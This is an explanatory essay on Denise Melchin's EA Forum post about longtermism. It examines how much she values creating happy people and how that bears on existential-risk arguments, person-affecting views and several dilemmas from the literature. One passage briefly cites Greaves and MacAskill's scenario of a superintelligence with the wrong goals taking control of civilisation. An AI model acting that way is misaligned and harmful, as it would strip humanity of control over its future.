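# Denise Melchin's "Why I am probably not a longtermist": the value of creating happy people

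## What does Melchin say about bringing happy people into existence?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect how many people will ever live, and which ones. A central question is whether the prospect of a happy life is a reason to create the person who would live it. The answer matters a great deal for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Humanity could last a very long time, and most of the people who would live in a long future do not exist yet and might never exist. Far more is at stake in that future if each of their happy lives would make the world better than if it would make little difference.

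Strong longtermism is the view that the long-term future is the most important consideration in our most important choices. One can accept longtermism without accepting the strong version. The philosopher Riedener, for instance, argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and meaningful. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should still plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

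People who value a big future usually start from total utilitarianism, or the total view, which says that an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains in total. On this view, adding a happy life improves the world as much as giving the same amount of wellbeing to someone who already exists. Suppose a good life contains 50 units of wellbeing. Leaving aside effects on everyone else, the total view implies that a couple who have a child with such a life do as much good as a doctor whose treatment gives a patient 50 units.

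Denise Melchin is a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In September 2021 she posted *Why I am probably not a longtermist* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She goes through her personal disagreements with longtermism by crux, meaning a point on which a change of mind would shift her conclusion, and explains what would convince her otherwise on each. She wrote "probably" because she had not investigated most of her cruxes thoroughly. In her own summary, she cares much more about making the future good than about making it long or big.

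### The first crux

Melchin titles her first crux "I find many aspects of utilitarianism uncompelling". She grants that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, but she thinks people who depart from total utilitarianism will probably not go "all the way" to longtermism, depending on how and where they depart from it.

Her own departure is not about time. She cares about people's wellbeing whenever it occurs, and very much wants to hand the world on to future generations in a good state. Someone who suffers in the year 2300 does not count for less because of the date. (Under her second crux, where she doubts that humanity is as wonderful as many longtermists suppose, she does add a condition. Helping people is equally good at any time only if future people are as morally deserving as people today.)

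Melchin places less value than a total utilitarian does on "bringing happy people into existence who would not have existed otherwise". Philosophers call these people contingent because whether they ever exist depends on the choice at hand. She writes that she is therefore "not too fussed" if humanity never becomes much bigger or spreads to the stars. She thinks creating happy people is valuable, but "much less valuable than making sure people are not in misery", so she is not extremely worried about the potential lost through extinction.

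Melchin qualifies that last step in two ways. She cares very much about the short-term harm extinction would do. And her lack of alarm over lost potential rests not only on population ethics but also on how good and how long she expects the future to be, which she discusses under other cruxes. The length matters because even a smaller value per life could add up to a great deal if there were enough lives.

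Some commenters took the first crux further than Melchin did. One asked how she weighed the preferences of future people, since she seemed sympathetic to making people happy over making happy people. Another answered on her behalf that she could care about those preferences on condition that the people come to exist, and that anyone with this kind of view has no welfare-related reason to ensure that humanity has a future. The first claim fits her text well, but the second doesn't, because she gives new happy lives some value, which is a welfare-related reason, though a weaker one than a total utilitarian would see.

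She confirmed this in the same thread. A commenter had offered her some reasons for optimism about the long-term future, but warned that these reasons assumed happy lives have at least nontrivial value compared to the disvalue of suffering, and that it was unclear from the post whether she agreed. Melchin replied that she "absolutely" values positive experiences, more so for making existing people happy, "but also somewhat for creating happy ...". She thought she just prioritised this "a bit less" than the longtermists around her, compared to avoiding misery.

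It is therefore a mistake to report that Melchin sees no value in creating happy people. The Stafforini website, an online bibliography, makes this mistake in its entry for Melchin (2021), where a machine-written abstract says she does not believe that bringing happy people into existence creates value. In her post, she states the opposite in almost the same words. The abstract also wrongly describes her as unconcerned with far-future generations. A commenter's five-point summary of her views was more accurate but still overstated them. It began with "person-affecting tendencies" that leave her unconcerned with reducing extinction risks. Melchin thanked the commenter and corrected the summary's inaccuracies, which the commenter attributed to sloppiness. "Unconcerned" is also hard to reconcile with her post, where she stresses how much she cares about the short-term impact of extinction.

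Some longtermists look forward to a "hedonium shockwave", a hypothetical future in which matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible spreads through space. Melchin considers such a future worthless. In the comments she adds that lives can contain bad things other than suffering, such as meaninglessness. So she is unenthusiastic about some very large futures partly because she doubts that the beings in them would have good lives, however much pleasure they felt. A total utilitarian who thinks wellbeing consists of more than pleasure could share that doubt.

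### New lives against existing people, happiness against misery

To compare Melchin's position with others, let the creation weight, w, be the value someone gives to a new happy life as a fraction of its value on the total view. Then w is 1 on the total view and 0 for someone who is neutral about creating happy people. Melchin's w is above 0 and below 1, but she doesn't give a figure.

It is hard to estimate how much Melchin values creating happy people, because the two options in her central comparison, creating happy people and making sure people are not in misery, differ in two ways. The first concerns new people and happiness, while the second concerns (mostly) existing people and suffering. Her view could therefore come from giving less weight to creating new people, or from giving more weight to suffering than to happiness.

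On the total view, creating a life worth 50 units is as good as raising a miserable person's welfare by 50 units. Someone who gives new lives a weight w of 0.2 and treats happiness and misery alike would count the new life as 10 and the relief of misery as 50, a ratio of one to five. Someone who gives new lives full weight but counts every unit of misery five times would count them as 50 and 250, which is the same ratio.

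The two weightings give different rankings when we add a third option, giving 50 units to an existing person who is already content. If w is 0.2, this option beats creating the new life by 50 to 10 and equals relieving the misery. If misery instead gets extra weight and creation isn't discounted, the third option only ties with creating the new life, and relieving misery is five times as good as either.

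Melchin seems both to discount creating happy people and to give extra weight to misery. Her post doesn't separate these views, but her reply in the comments does. There she says she values positive experiences "more so" for existing people than for new ones. She also ranks positive experience in general somewhat lower, relative to avoiding misery, than her longtermist acquaintances do. She doesn't say how large the discount or the extra weight is.

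In the post, Melchin values creating happy people "much" less than preventing misery, while in the comments she says she prioritises it only "a bit" less than the longtermists around her do. These statements are compatible because they make different comparisons. Longtermists, and even total utilitarians, can also put preventing misery well ahead of creating happiness. A total utilitarian can do so if misery is typically more intense than happiness, since relieving someone at minus 200 units does more good than creating someone at plus 50. So the sentence about misery would not by itself mark a break with the total view. Melchin breaks with that view slightly earlier in the same paragraph, where she says that she values new happy lives less than a total utilitarian does. Her w might be fairly high if "a bit" is the better guide to the size of that gap, or low if "much" is, so the text supports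 only a range.

### Does "person-affecting" fit?

Melchin never uses the term "person-affecting" in the post. A commenter introduced it, inferring that she found a person-affecting form of utilitarianism most plausible and warning her that such views are hard to define and have very counter-intuitive implications. The commenter who wrote the five-point summary used the term later.

On person-affecting views, we judge outcomes or acts by how they affect people, so the fact that a life would be happy gives no reason to create it. Jan Narveson, a philosopher who wrote on population in the 1970s, supplied the slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Person-affecting views differ on cases in which who exists depends on what we do. On narrow views, only gains and losses to the same individuals count. On wide views, it is also better if happier people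 exist in place of less happy ones.

One commenter in the thread worked through a small menu that brings out the difference. Suppose you can create a person with a good life, create a different person with a flourishing life, or create nobody. On either kind of view you may create nobody. On a narrow view you may also pick either of the two lives, since neither person would be worse off for your choice. On a wide view you may not pick the merely good life while the flourishing one is available. (Cases like this raise the non-identity problem, a standard difficulty for narrow views.)

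If all that matters is whether a given individual is better or worse off, and nobody is better or worse off for never having existed, it is hard to see what is wrong with creating someone who will be in torment. Another commenter raised this point and found the implication "very implausible". Many people drawn to person-affecting views therefore hold the Asymmetry, the view that the misery of a life is a strong reason not to create it, but its happiness is no reason, or only a weak one, to create it. The allowance for a weak reason goes back to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who named the Asymmetry in the early 1980s.

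Suffering-focused views form a related family. In a general introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding describe them as giving foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than mere discomfort. Such views can still value happiness, and *Suffering-focused ethics*, an entry in the EA Forum's topic guide, includes some that assign intrinsic value to positive states.

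| View | Creation weight (w) | How Melchin compares |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | She values new happy lives less |
| Narrow person-affecting view | 0 | She shares the preference for existing people, but her w is above 0 |
| Wide person-affecting view | 0 for an extra life; a happier person in place of a less happy one still counts as better | As above; she does not discuss replacing one possible person with another |
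| The Asymmetry, in McMahan's wording | 0, or small | Fits if her "somewhat" is small |
| Suffering-focused view | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | She gives misery priority, of unstated strength |
| Melchin | Above 0, below 1 | |

So she does not hold a person-affecting view on the strict definition. The label does fairly describe the direction in which she leans away from total utilitarianism, which is perhaps all that "tendencies" meant. McMahan's wording of the Asymmetry fits her view better. She does not explicitly state its first half, but she wants to prevent lasting futures as bad as the present or worse, and most of the people who would suffer in them are not yet born. Whether she accepts the second half depends on how weak a "relatively weak" reason has to be. She clearly does if w is 0.1, but it would be hard to say so if w is 0.7.

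### What would change her mind

Melchin lists four things that could move her on this crux.

Melchin wants the values other people hold on reflection to prevail, not just her own. If most people in the world turned out to want a larger human population in the long run, she would give that a much higher priority. She would not simply add up individual preferences. She looks more to the preferences of a wide variety of groups, so that rarer worldviews are considered and no group gains influence by outbreeding the others or spreading its values through imperialism. A commenter replied that most people do seem to value creating happy people quite a bit, a claim that surveys could test.

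Melchin would give extra weight to the values of those who suffer most. If they thought the long-term future worth prioritising over their own current pain, she would take this very seriously. The same commenter suggested that the people who suffer most may be future people, who would presumably wish that more of their ancestors had been longtermists. That is a good reason to prevent terrible futures, which she already accepts as a possible priority, but it doesn't make creating happy people more valuable.

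Melchin could also be persuaded by an argument for moral realism, together with an argument that utilitarianism is the correct theory within it. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and Melchin had yet to see a plain-language explanation of why it makes sense. One commenter objected that this cannot count against longtermism specifically, because if there are no moral truths, the case for helping people today is no more true than the case for helping people in the far future. That is right about realism, but Melchin does not use anti-realism as a premise against longtermism. She starts from what she values, and a proof that utilitarianism is true would give her a reason to override those values. The commenter also worried that, on her terms, argument could be worthwhile only if realism were true, but her list of what would persuade her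 includes other things.

The last item is a change in the world. If everyone suddenly had as good a quality of life as she has, she would be happy to turn to making the future big and long. Even then, someone with a w of 0 would not want a bigger future for the sake of the new happy lives in it, so her willingness to switch is further evidence that she gives such lives real value. Her bar is also well above the absence of misery, since people who are getting by, with lives less good than hers, would still come before the creation of new people. This suggests that her preference for those who already exist is partly independent of her concern about suffering.

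Only the argument for realism and utilitarianism would raise her w to 1. Learning what other people value, or what the worst off value, would change what she works towards out of respect for them, but it might not change her own valuation. In the improved world, her values would be the same, but the more urgent work would already be done.

In later Forum comments, collected in *All of D_M_x's Comments + Replies*, Melchin said she still liked the post but had meant it only as a brief exploration of her personal disagreements with longtermism, not as a strong case against it. She thought a strong case would argue from several value systems, address the empirical side of choosing between causes, and be much more thorough. By then the EA Handbook, a set of readings for newcomers to the movement, featured her post as its critical piece on longtermism. She admitted that a small, selfish part of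 her was happy about this, but a much bigger part wished that someone had written something more substantial, and she was "a bit appalled" that hers seemed to be the best available.

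## How far does her view weaken the argument from a vast future?

The effect of Melchin's discount depends on how many lives it applies to. Someone with a creation weight (w) of 0.1 can reasonably put present people first if the future holds only a few times as many people as are alive today, but if it holds a hundred trillion, a tenth of the value the total view assigns to those lives is still overwhelming.

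### The argument from astronomical stakes

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10 billion biological humans. On these assumptions, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If minds can run on computers, it loses about 10²⁹.

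Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, concluded from this that utilitarians should focus less on hurrying to settle space than on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could realistically shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. For a utilitarian, cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. The EA Forum's topic entry *astronomical waste* suggests the name "astronomical stakes" for what we would lose by never expanding, to distinguish it from what we would lose by delay.

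The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare these stakes with the best we can do for people today. Combining Bostrom's reasoning with that of Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, gives an argument along these lines:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. On average, their lives would be well worth living.
3. Adding a happy life improves the outcome by as much as the total view says.
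4. So extinction in the near future would be astronomically bad, far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.
5. We can lower the chance of extinction by a small but real amount, at a cost we can afford.
6. So lowering it does far more expected good than the best ways of helping people today.

Only step 3 requires that new happy lives count. Someone with a w of 0 rejects that step, which stops the argument. Melchin accepts a weaker version of the step, so for her the argument continues with a lower value for those lives.

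Greaves and MacAskill's argument starts from a very large number of future people. In their scenarios, there will be 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion lives per century, and there could be 10⁴⁵ if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number even when they are improbable. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² people. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and 10¹⁸ as a low one. They also give a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ for readers who think space settlement and digital minds have no chance.

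### How small would w have to be?

This calculation is only illustrative. Let E be the number of people now alive, about 8 billion, and let N be the expected number of future people if we avert extinction. Assume for now that all the future people would be happy, and count each existing person as one life. Averting extinction is then worth E + wN, and future people outweigh present ones when w is greater than E/N.

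| Assumption about the future | N | w above which future people outweigh present ones |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 0.000000000000008 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 0.000000008 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 0.00008 |
| Extinction risk of one in six every century, 10 billion births per century | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.16 |

In the first three rows, no discount that Melchin could plausibly have in mind makes a difference. Even if w were a thousandth, on the restricted estimate there would still be 12 times as much at stake for future people as for present ones. Melchin says she values creating happy people "somewhat", which would be a strange way to describe a weight of a thousandth.

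The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell holds a hybrid view close to hers, that we have strong reasons to care about people who exist and weaker reasons to create happy lives. On such a view, the weaker reasons add up when a very large number of such lives could be created.

A discount can matter sooner when we choose between particular ways of spending money, because then costs come in too. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for helping people today is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On their low estimate of the future, spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 0.3 future lives in expectation, so bednets come out ahead for anyone with a w below about 0.08. But $100 spent on preventing pandemics adds 200 lives on the same estimate, and w would have to be around 0.0001 before bednets did better. (On the restricted estimate,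 bednets beat both even for a total utilitarian.)

### Her doubt about existential security

Melchin's discount could matter most in the last row of the table, which is also the closest to the future she expects. Her main concern about the length of the future is that existential security, a lasting state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is very low, seems really hard to reach. She notes that extinction risks have been rising in recent decades, and finds it weird to jump from there to the claim that the long-term future holds lots of value, since that is true only if we get rid of the risks.

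One commenter on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* didn't see the problem, arguing that the best possible future is worth the same whether our chance of missing it is 5% or 99.99%, and that the more we value it, the more reason we have to work on the risk. This is right if the danger comes only once, but if it returns every century, averting extinction now gains us only the time until the next disaster.

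*High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out the mathematics. In the simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of all future centuries is v(1 − r)/r. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If all of that is extinction risk and it never falls, the expected value of the future is five centuries' worth. With 10 billion births per century, N is 5 × 10¹⁰.

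A w of 0.1 now reverses the result. The future counts for 5 billion lives and the present for 8 billion. Neither the discount nor the doubt would do this alone. With a w of 1, future people still outweigh present ones by about six to one, and with a w of 0.1 but a future of 10¹⁴ people, they do so by more than a thousand to one. (Thorstad thinks the doubt does a lot of damage even on the total view. In his simple model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, so removing a trillionth of it may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.)

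But changing either of two assumptions can undo the reversal. Bostrom estimates that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person now alive, and global life expectancy is about 73. If we count only those remaining years, people now alive would lose the equivalent of about 4.4 billion full lives. The threshold for w then falls to 0.09, so a w of 0.1 is no longer low enough. Population growth has a larger effect. Thorstad also considers a model in which value grows steadily, so that the second century is worth twice the first and the third is worth three times the first. If births grow this way from 10 billion, N is 3 × 10¹¹ and the threshold is below 0.03.

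Any chance that the risk falls permanently makes the biggest difference. Suppose we add a 0.03% chance of a future with 10¹⁴ people to the constant-risk baseline. This would add 3 × 10¹⁰ expected lives, just enough to bring future people level with present ones when w is 0.1.

Many longtermists think the chance is far higher than that. They believe we are living through a "time of perils", in which new technologies make the risk temporarily high. Thorstad agrees that this would be the best way to defend the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, but he thinks the evidence for it is weak. A commenter replying to Melchin thought it was strong, arguing that AI and engineered pandemics are dangers of a transition, and that the coordination problems are so hard that a civilisation able to solve them would keep them solved. The commenter added that settling space would protect us from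 disasters confined to Earth, and concluded that an extremely long future is much more than 10% likely if we survive this period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, suggests that 5 or 10% is a reasonable probability for something ensuring our long-term survival. Even a 5% chance of 10¹⁴ people would lower the threshold for w to less than 0.002.

Melchin was not convinced. She wondered how much of the belief in existential security comes from a higher baseline optimism about humanity than hers. When people picked up on her remark about totalitarianism, she replied that even a totalitarian world would have to stay totalitarian permanently to be secure. But she asked for solid arguments on the point, and later linked to a post by Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, about how pandemic risks could stay solved.

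Another way she can resist the argument is to appeal to her dislike of basing decisions on rough expected value calculations that depend mostly on a small, uncertain probability. She dislikes this partly because her own record with such decisions is very poor. Greaves and MacAskill also say that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to their case. Her distrust could be a good reason to ignore a 0.03% chance of a vast future, but it is harder to ignore a 5% chance. So, to put present people first on this calculation, someone with a w of 0.1 has to think existential security very unlikely, and not just be pessimistic about our chances.

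### If misery counts for more

The calculations so far assume that every future life is happy. If 90% of future people have lives at +1 and 10% have lives at −1, the average on the total view is +0.8, so a bigger future is better. Someone who holds a version of the Asymmetry with a weak reason to create happy people might count the happy lives at a tenth of their value and the miserable lives in full. The average would then be 0.09 − 0.1, or −0.01.

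A larger population then lowers the total. With 10¹⁴ future people, the total is minus a trillion, compared with plus 8 billion for the people now alive, and averting extinction looks like a mistake. The proportions are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If only 5% of lives were miserable, the average would be positive again, at +0.045.

Melchin does not conclude that extinction would be good. A commenter listed conclusions that views like hers might lead to, the last being that we should invite extinction, but made clear that Melchin was not claiming any of them. There are also ways to give misery extra weight without concluding that extinction would be good. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a choice in which Adam stands for the present generation. In one option he lives alone. In the other, we also create Eve and Cain, who have good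 lives, and Abel, whose life is slightly bad. If only complaints count, we should choose the option in which Adam lives alone, because Abel is the only person in either option with a complaint.

Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that merely justify doing it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but they might justify creating all three people, including Abel.

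Thomas goes on to sketch a theory for comparing two options when one contains more people than the other. We add up three things. The first is the effect on people who will exist either way. The second is the difference in welfare between the people who exist only in one option and an equal number of those who exist only in the other. The third is the welfare of the surplus people, but only if it is negative overall. Under uncertainty, we do the same with expected numbers and expected welfare. In the 90/10 example, the surplus people have positive welfare overall, so they count neither for nor against continuing, and the choice depends only on the interests of the people now alive. Melchin could adopt something like this and add a weak reason in favour of creating happy lives.

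### Longtermism without the total view

Giving extra weight to misery also gives us more reason to improve the future, whatever its effect on our reasons for prolonging it. Thomas concludes that many views on which the Asymmetry holds will require the present generation to make sacrifices to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about longtermism in general. They accept that person-affecting views tend to resist the argument about extinction, but their other main example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control of civilisation, or an authoritarian leader could use one to entrench an ideology indefinitely. Either regime might spread through space and contain enormous numbers of people or digital minds. If a large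 population will exist whatever we do, w does not matter, because we are choosing how well those lives go. Narrow person-affecting views are an exception, since our choice would usually change which individuals exist. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill estimated that spending $100 on reducing these risks does as much good as saving 100 lives, even on the restricted estimate of the future, which is 4,000 times as much good as spending it on bednets. They had no hard evidence for the numbers, and their figure also covers AI catastrophes that would leave nobody alive.

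Several of Melchin's commenters made the same argument. One wrote that if only totalitarianism could make the future stable, then it is really important to fight totalitarianism. Another asked why she wasn't interested in AI alignment, given that misaligned AI could lock in vast amounts of suffering this century, perhaps among digital minds. Melchin had already allowed for such cases. She doubts that we can reliably do good more than about a century ahead, but she makes an exception for preventing or shaping "lock-in" scenarios, from which humanity could never escape, as long as they would be about as bad as the present or worse. She said that finding one we could avoid would likely change her feelings about longtermism. Her population ethics gives her no reason to reject this form of longtermism, so the remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns whether such scenarios are coming and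 whether we can do anything about them.

Even a fairly short future contains a lot of people whose lives she would count in full. If humanity survives for another five centuries with 10 billion births in each, 50 billion people will be born, six times as many as are alive now. A commenter suggested that Melchin might therefore be a "medium-termist", who would prefer tackling climate change to giving out bednets. Shulman goes much further. He argues that even for someone who cares only about people who will exist whatever we do, a small chance that there will be very many of them could dominate the calculation.

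Finally, people can want to prevent extinction for the sake of those already alive. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that if extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, it belongs in the same broad category as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should treat reducing the risk as very important but "not completely dominating". Melchin likes this approach. In a list of links she added under her post, she said she "could not be more supportive" of making the case for work on existential risk with empirical arguments instead of philosophical ones.

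Whether the case succeeds depends on the level of risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume, very conservatively, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and they think $1 billion could prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If every catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, $100 saves 0.008 of their lives in expectation, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets. But if the chance is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the same $100 saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets. At that level of risk, Melchin could put AI safety ahead of bednets even with a w of 0.

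Counting only existing people can also favour taking enormous risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone. In his more detailed models, a short pause before launch is often better, and he leaves the value of possible future generations for later work. Melchin gives those generations some weight, so for her, losing them would also count against taking the risk.

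## Do the standard objections to person-affecting views apply to hers?

Most objections to person-affecting views target strict neutrality about creating happy people, which means a creation weight (w) of 0. Melchin's w is above 0, so she already accepts the conclusion of several of these arguments. But with small changes, some of them also count against any w below 1.

### Intuitions, definitions and moral realism

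A commenter on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* warned that person-affecting views are counter-intuitive and hard to define. The commenter also objected to Melchin's method, arguing that we should not reach ethical conclusions from what we find intuitively appealing without considering the main arguments for and against.

Melchin gives no argument for valuing new happy lives less. But counter-intuitive implications count against a view only if intuitions are evidence, and then they count against the total view too. Even Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who criticizes person-affecting views, describes several troubling implications of the total view in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. Suppose everyone now alive will have a wonderful life. On the total view, we ought to make all these lives barely worth living if this lets us create enough extra people whose lives are also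 barely worth living. Melchin can't fully avoid this conclusion. If she simply adds up welfare with a w of 0.1, it takes ten times as many extra people to justify the sacrifice, but some number is enough. Someone with a w of 0 never has to make the sacrifice.

In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, the legal scholar Adler sets out a precise view that compares two outcomes by the size and weight of individuals' gains and losses between them. Melchin's view is less well defined. She discounts people "who would not have existed otherwise", but doesn't say whether "otherwise" means under one particular alternative or under any of the available options, and the difference matters.

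The same commenter read Melchin as thinking that arguments could give her reason to change her mind only if moral realism were true, and objected that this would make debating longtermism pointless. If she did think so, the complaint about her method would also give her little reason to change her mind. But an anti-realist can care whether her values are consistent. Melchin gives weight to people's "reflected values", so a conflict between her own judgments about new lives would be something to reflect on.

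Some anti-realists think the demand for a complete theory is a mistake. Lukas Gloor argues this in a comment on Thornley's *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), posted on the EA Forum as EJT. Gloor grants that person-affecting views give no satisfying answer to what is best for possible people, but denies that this is a problem. He thinks we can care primarily about people who exist or are sure to exist, and treat possible people with minimal decency. For example, we shouldn't have an unhappy child if we could have had a happier one with basically no sacrifice. Thornley replied that some of his arguments don't depend on a theory of what is best, and Gloor agreed that he needed to answer those arguments.

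### If a flourishing life is better than a mediocre one

A commenter in Melchin's thread argued that creating happy people is good. The commenter reasoned that a flourishing life is better than a mediocre one, and a mediocre life is as good as non-existence, so a flourishing life is better than non-existence. This argument assumes transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is better than C.

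Other commenters offered several replies. One, citing the philosopher Larry Temkin, suggested denying that "better than" is transitive. The same commenter suggested an alternative based on the work of Christine Korsgaard, for whom value is always value for someone. Ranking a mediocre life against non-existence may then be meaningless, since there is nobody for whom non-existence is better or worse. Another reply is that existence and non-existence are incomparable, though this makes it hard to compare worlds with different numbers of people. Finally, what we may do could depend on the options, so that creating a mediocre life is fine when the alternative is creating nobody but wrong when we could create a flourishing one.

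Melchin doesn't need any of these replies. If a flourishing life contains 80 units of wellbeing, she values creating it at 80w, and the argument requires only that this value be greater than zero.

The same goes for an argument by the philosopher Tomi Francis, which EJT reports. Melchin can accept every step of it. A hundred people exist, each at welfare 40. We could raise them to 41 and add ten billion people at 41, which seems better, since the hundred all gain and the new people are happy. It seems better still to leave the hundred at 40 and put the ten billion at 100. By transitivity, the last outcome is better than the first, and the only difference between them is ten billion extra happy people.

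The main argument of *It's Good To Create Happy People*, a blog essay from December 2025, uses two buttons. The first creates Frank, who will live to 70, and sends Bob a vial of medicine that would give him three more months of life. After pressing it, we can press the second, which redirects the vial to Frank before Bob hears about it. Bob is then as well off as if we had pressed neither button, and Frank lives to 90. It seems that we should press each button. If so, we should also press a single button with their combined effect, which is just to create Frank.

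Again, Melchin agrees that creating Frank is good. But the case becomes a problem for her if the first button creates Frank at 10 and does nothing for Bob, and the second raises Frank to 100 but lowers Bob by 50.

| Choice | Frank | Bob | Value if w is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First button | New life at 10 | No change | +1 |
| Second button, once Frank exists | Gains 90 | Loses 50 | +40 |
| One button that does both | New life at 100 | Loses 50 | −40 |

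Once Frank exists, his welfare counts in full, so the second button is worth pressing. Each step is good, but the combination is bad. If Bob's loss were 89, the second button would still be worth pressing, but the combination would be good only if w were above 0.89. By starting Frank at a lower level and increasing Bob's loss, we can push the required w as close to 1 as we like.

Melchin could reply that our reasons change when someone comes into existence. Parents can owe a child sacrifices they had no reason to make in order to have the child, and people who foresee those sacrifices may reasonably decide not to have one. So we shouldn't press the first button if we know we will then have to press the second. The essay rejects a reply like this on the grounds that the chance to do more good later can't count against doing something good now. That worry is reasonable in the button case, but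 the same pattern is familiar from ordinary decisions about having children.

### Creating people who will suffer

Taken strictly, the idea that nobody is better or worse off for existing makes creating a tortured life neutral, just like creating a happy one. When this problem came up in Melchin's thread, one commenter suggested that creating a tortured life might be neutral in itself, but that we have reason to end the life once it exists. The commenter also suggested that there might be a moral constraint against creating such lives, because doing so shows a callous disregard for life, but conceded that both replies might seem ad hoc.

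The Asymmetry avoids the problem, but its defenders have to explain why existence can be bad for someone in a way that matters, but not good for them in the same way. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (2024) bases an explanation on complaints. If we create Zeke, whose life contains 60 years of suffering and no happiness, he has a complaint against our act. If we don't create Eve, who would have had 60 happy years, she has no complaint because she never exists.

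Melchin's discount raises a milder version of the problem if it covers misery as well as happiness. With a w of 0.1, creating a life at −50 would be only as bad as making an existing person 5 units worse off, so it would be wrong to make someone 6 units worse off to prevent it. That is hardly more plausible than neutrality. Her post mentions a discount only for "happy people", and she should keep it that way. But then she needs to explain the difference, and Pummer's explanation would support a full discount rather than a partial one, because Eve has no complaint at all if we don't create her.

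### The same number of people, but different ones

Our choices affect who will exist as well as how well people live. In Pummer's example, a policy of cutting carbon emissions changes when people conceive children. The effects accumulate until, after two centuries, everyone alive is someone who would not have existed without the policy. This creates the non-identity problem. If the people in a worse future have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed, it is hard to say whom we have harmed.

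Suppose a lax policy leads to a million future people at wellbeing 6, and a strict policy leads to a million different people at 8. If the same people existed under both policies, the strict one would be better for them by 2 million units in total. But if Melchin discounts all contingent people by multiplying their wellbeing by w, the difference of 2 per person shrinks to 2w. If w is 0.1, the total is 200,000 units, and a loss of 500,000 units to present people would be enough to rule out the strict policy.

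This clashes with her concern for people's wellbeing regardless of when it happens and her wish to hand on the world in a good state. Almost any policy with large effects two centuries from now will change who is alive then, so the discount would apply to most of what we can do for distant generations.

A wide version of her view restores the full gain. It matches each person under one policy with a person under the other, counts the differences in their welfare in full, and applies the discount w only to the welfare of the people left over. If the strict policy led to 1.2 million people at 8, the matched million would contribute 2 million units and the extra 200,000 people would contribute 1.6 million times w. Melchin doesn't say in her post which version she holds, though the wide one fits her remarks about future generations better.

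### Thornley's dilemma

In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley (2024) argues against any view, narrow or wide, on which we may create happy people but don't have to, other things being equal.

Suppose we can create either Amy at welfare 1 or Bobby at 100. On narrow views, we may do either. Now add the option of creating both at 10. EJT argues that narrow views have an implausible implication whatever we may now do:

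- If we may still create Amy alone, we may leave her at 1 when we could have put her at 10 and added another person with a good life.
- If we may create both, we may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 for the sake of adding one mediocre life.
- If we may create only Bobby, then a new option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

On wide views, we have to create Bobby when the choice is between him and Amy. This causes difficulty when we decide about them separately. Suppose pulling a left lever creates Amy with a welfare level of 1, and pulling a right lever prevents the creation of Bobby, who would have a welfare level of 100. We may pull the left lever, since we may create a happy person, and we may later pull the right one, since we don't have to create a happy person. But if someone ties the levers together, we have to choose between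 Amy and Bobby, so pulling both is wrong.

It seems odd that a piece of string could make this difference. Defenders of wide views could say that pulling both levers is always wrong, but then what we may do depends on our past choices. A friend who once declined to have a very happy child might now be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one, even if that child's life would be wonderful.

Melchin writes about what is valuable, and she doesn't say that creating happy people is always optional. If she thinks we should do what is best, then her view implies that we should create Bobby in all these cases, with or without the string, as long as w is above 0. This needn't oblige anyone to have children, because real parents make sacrifices. With a w of 0.1, a child's life worth 50 would justify a sacrifice by the parents of at most 5.

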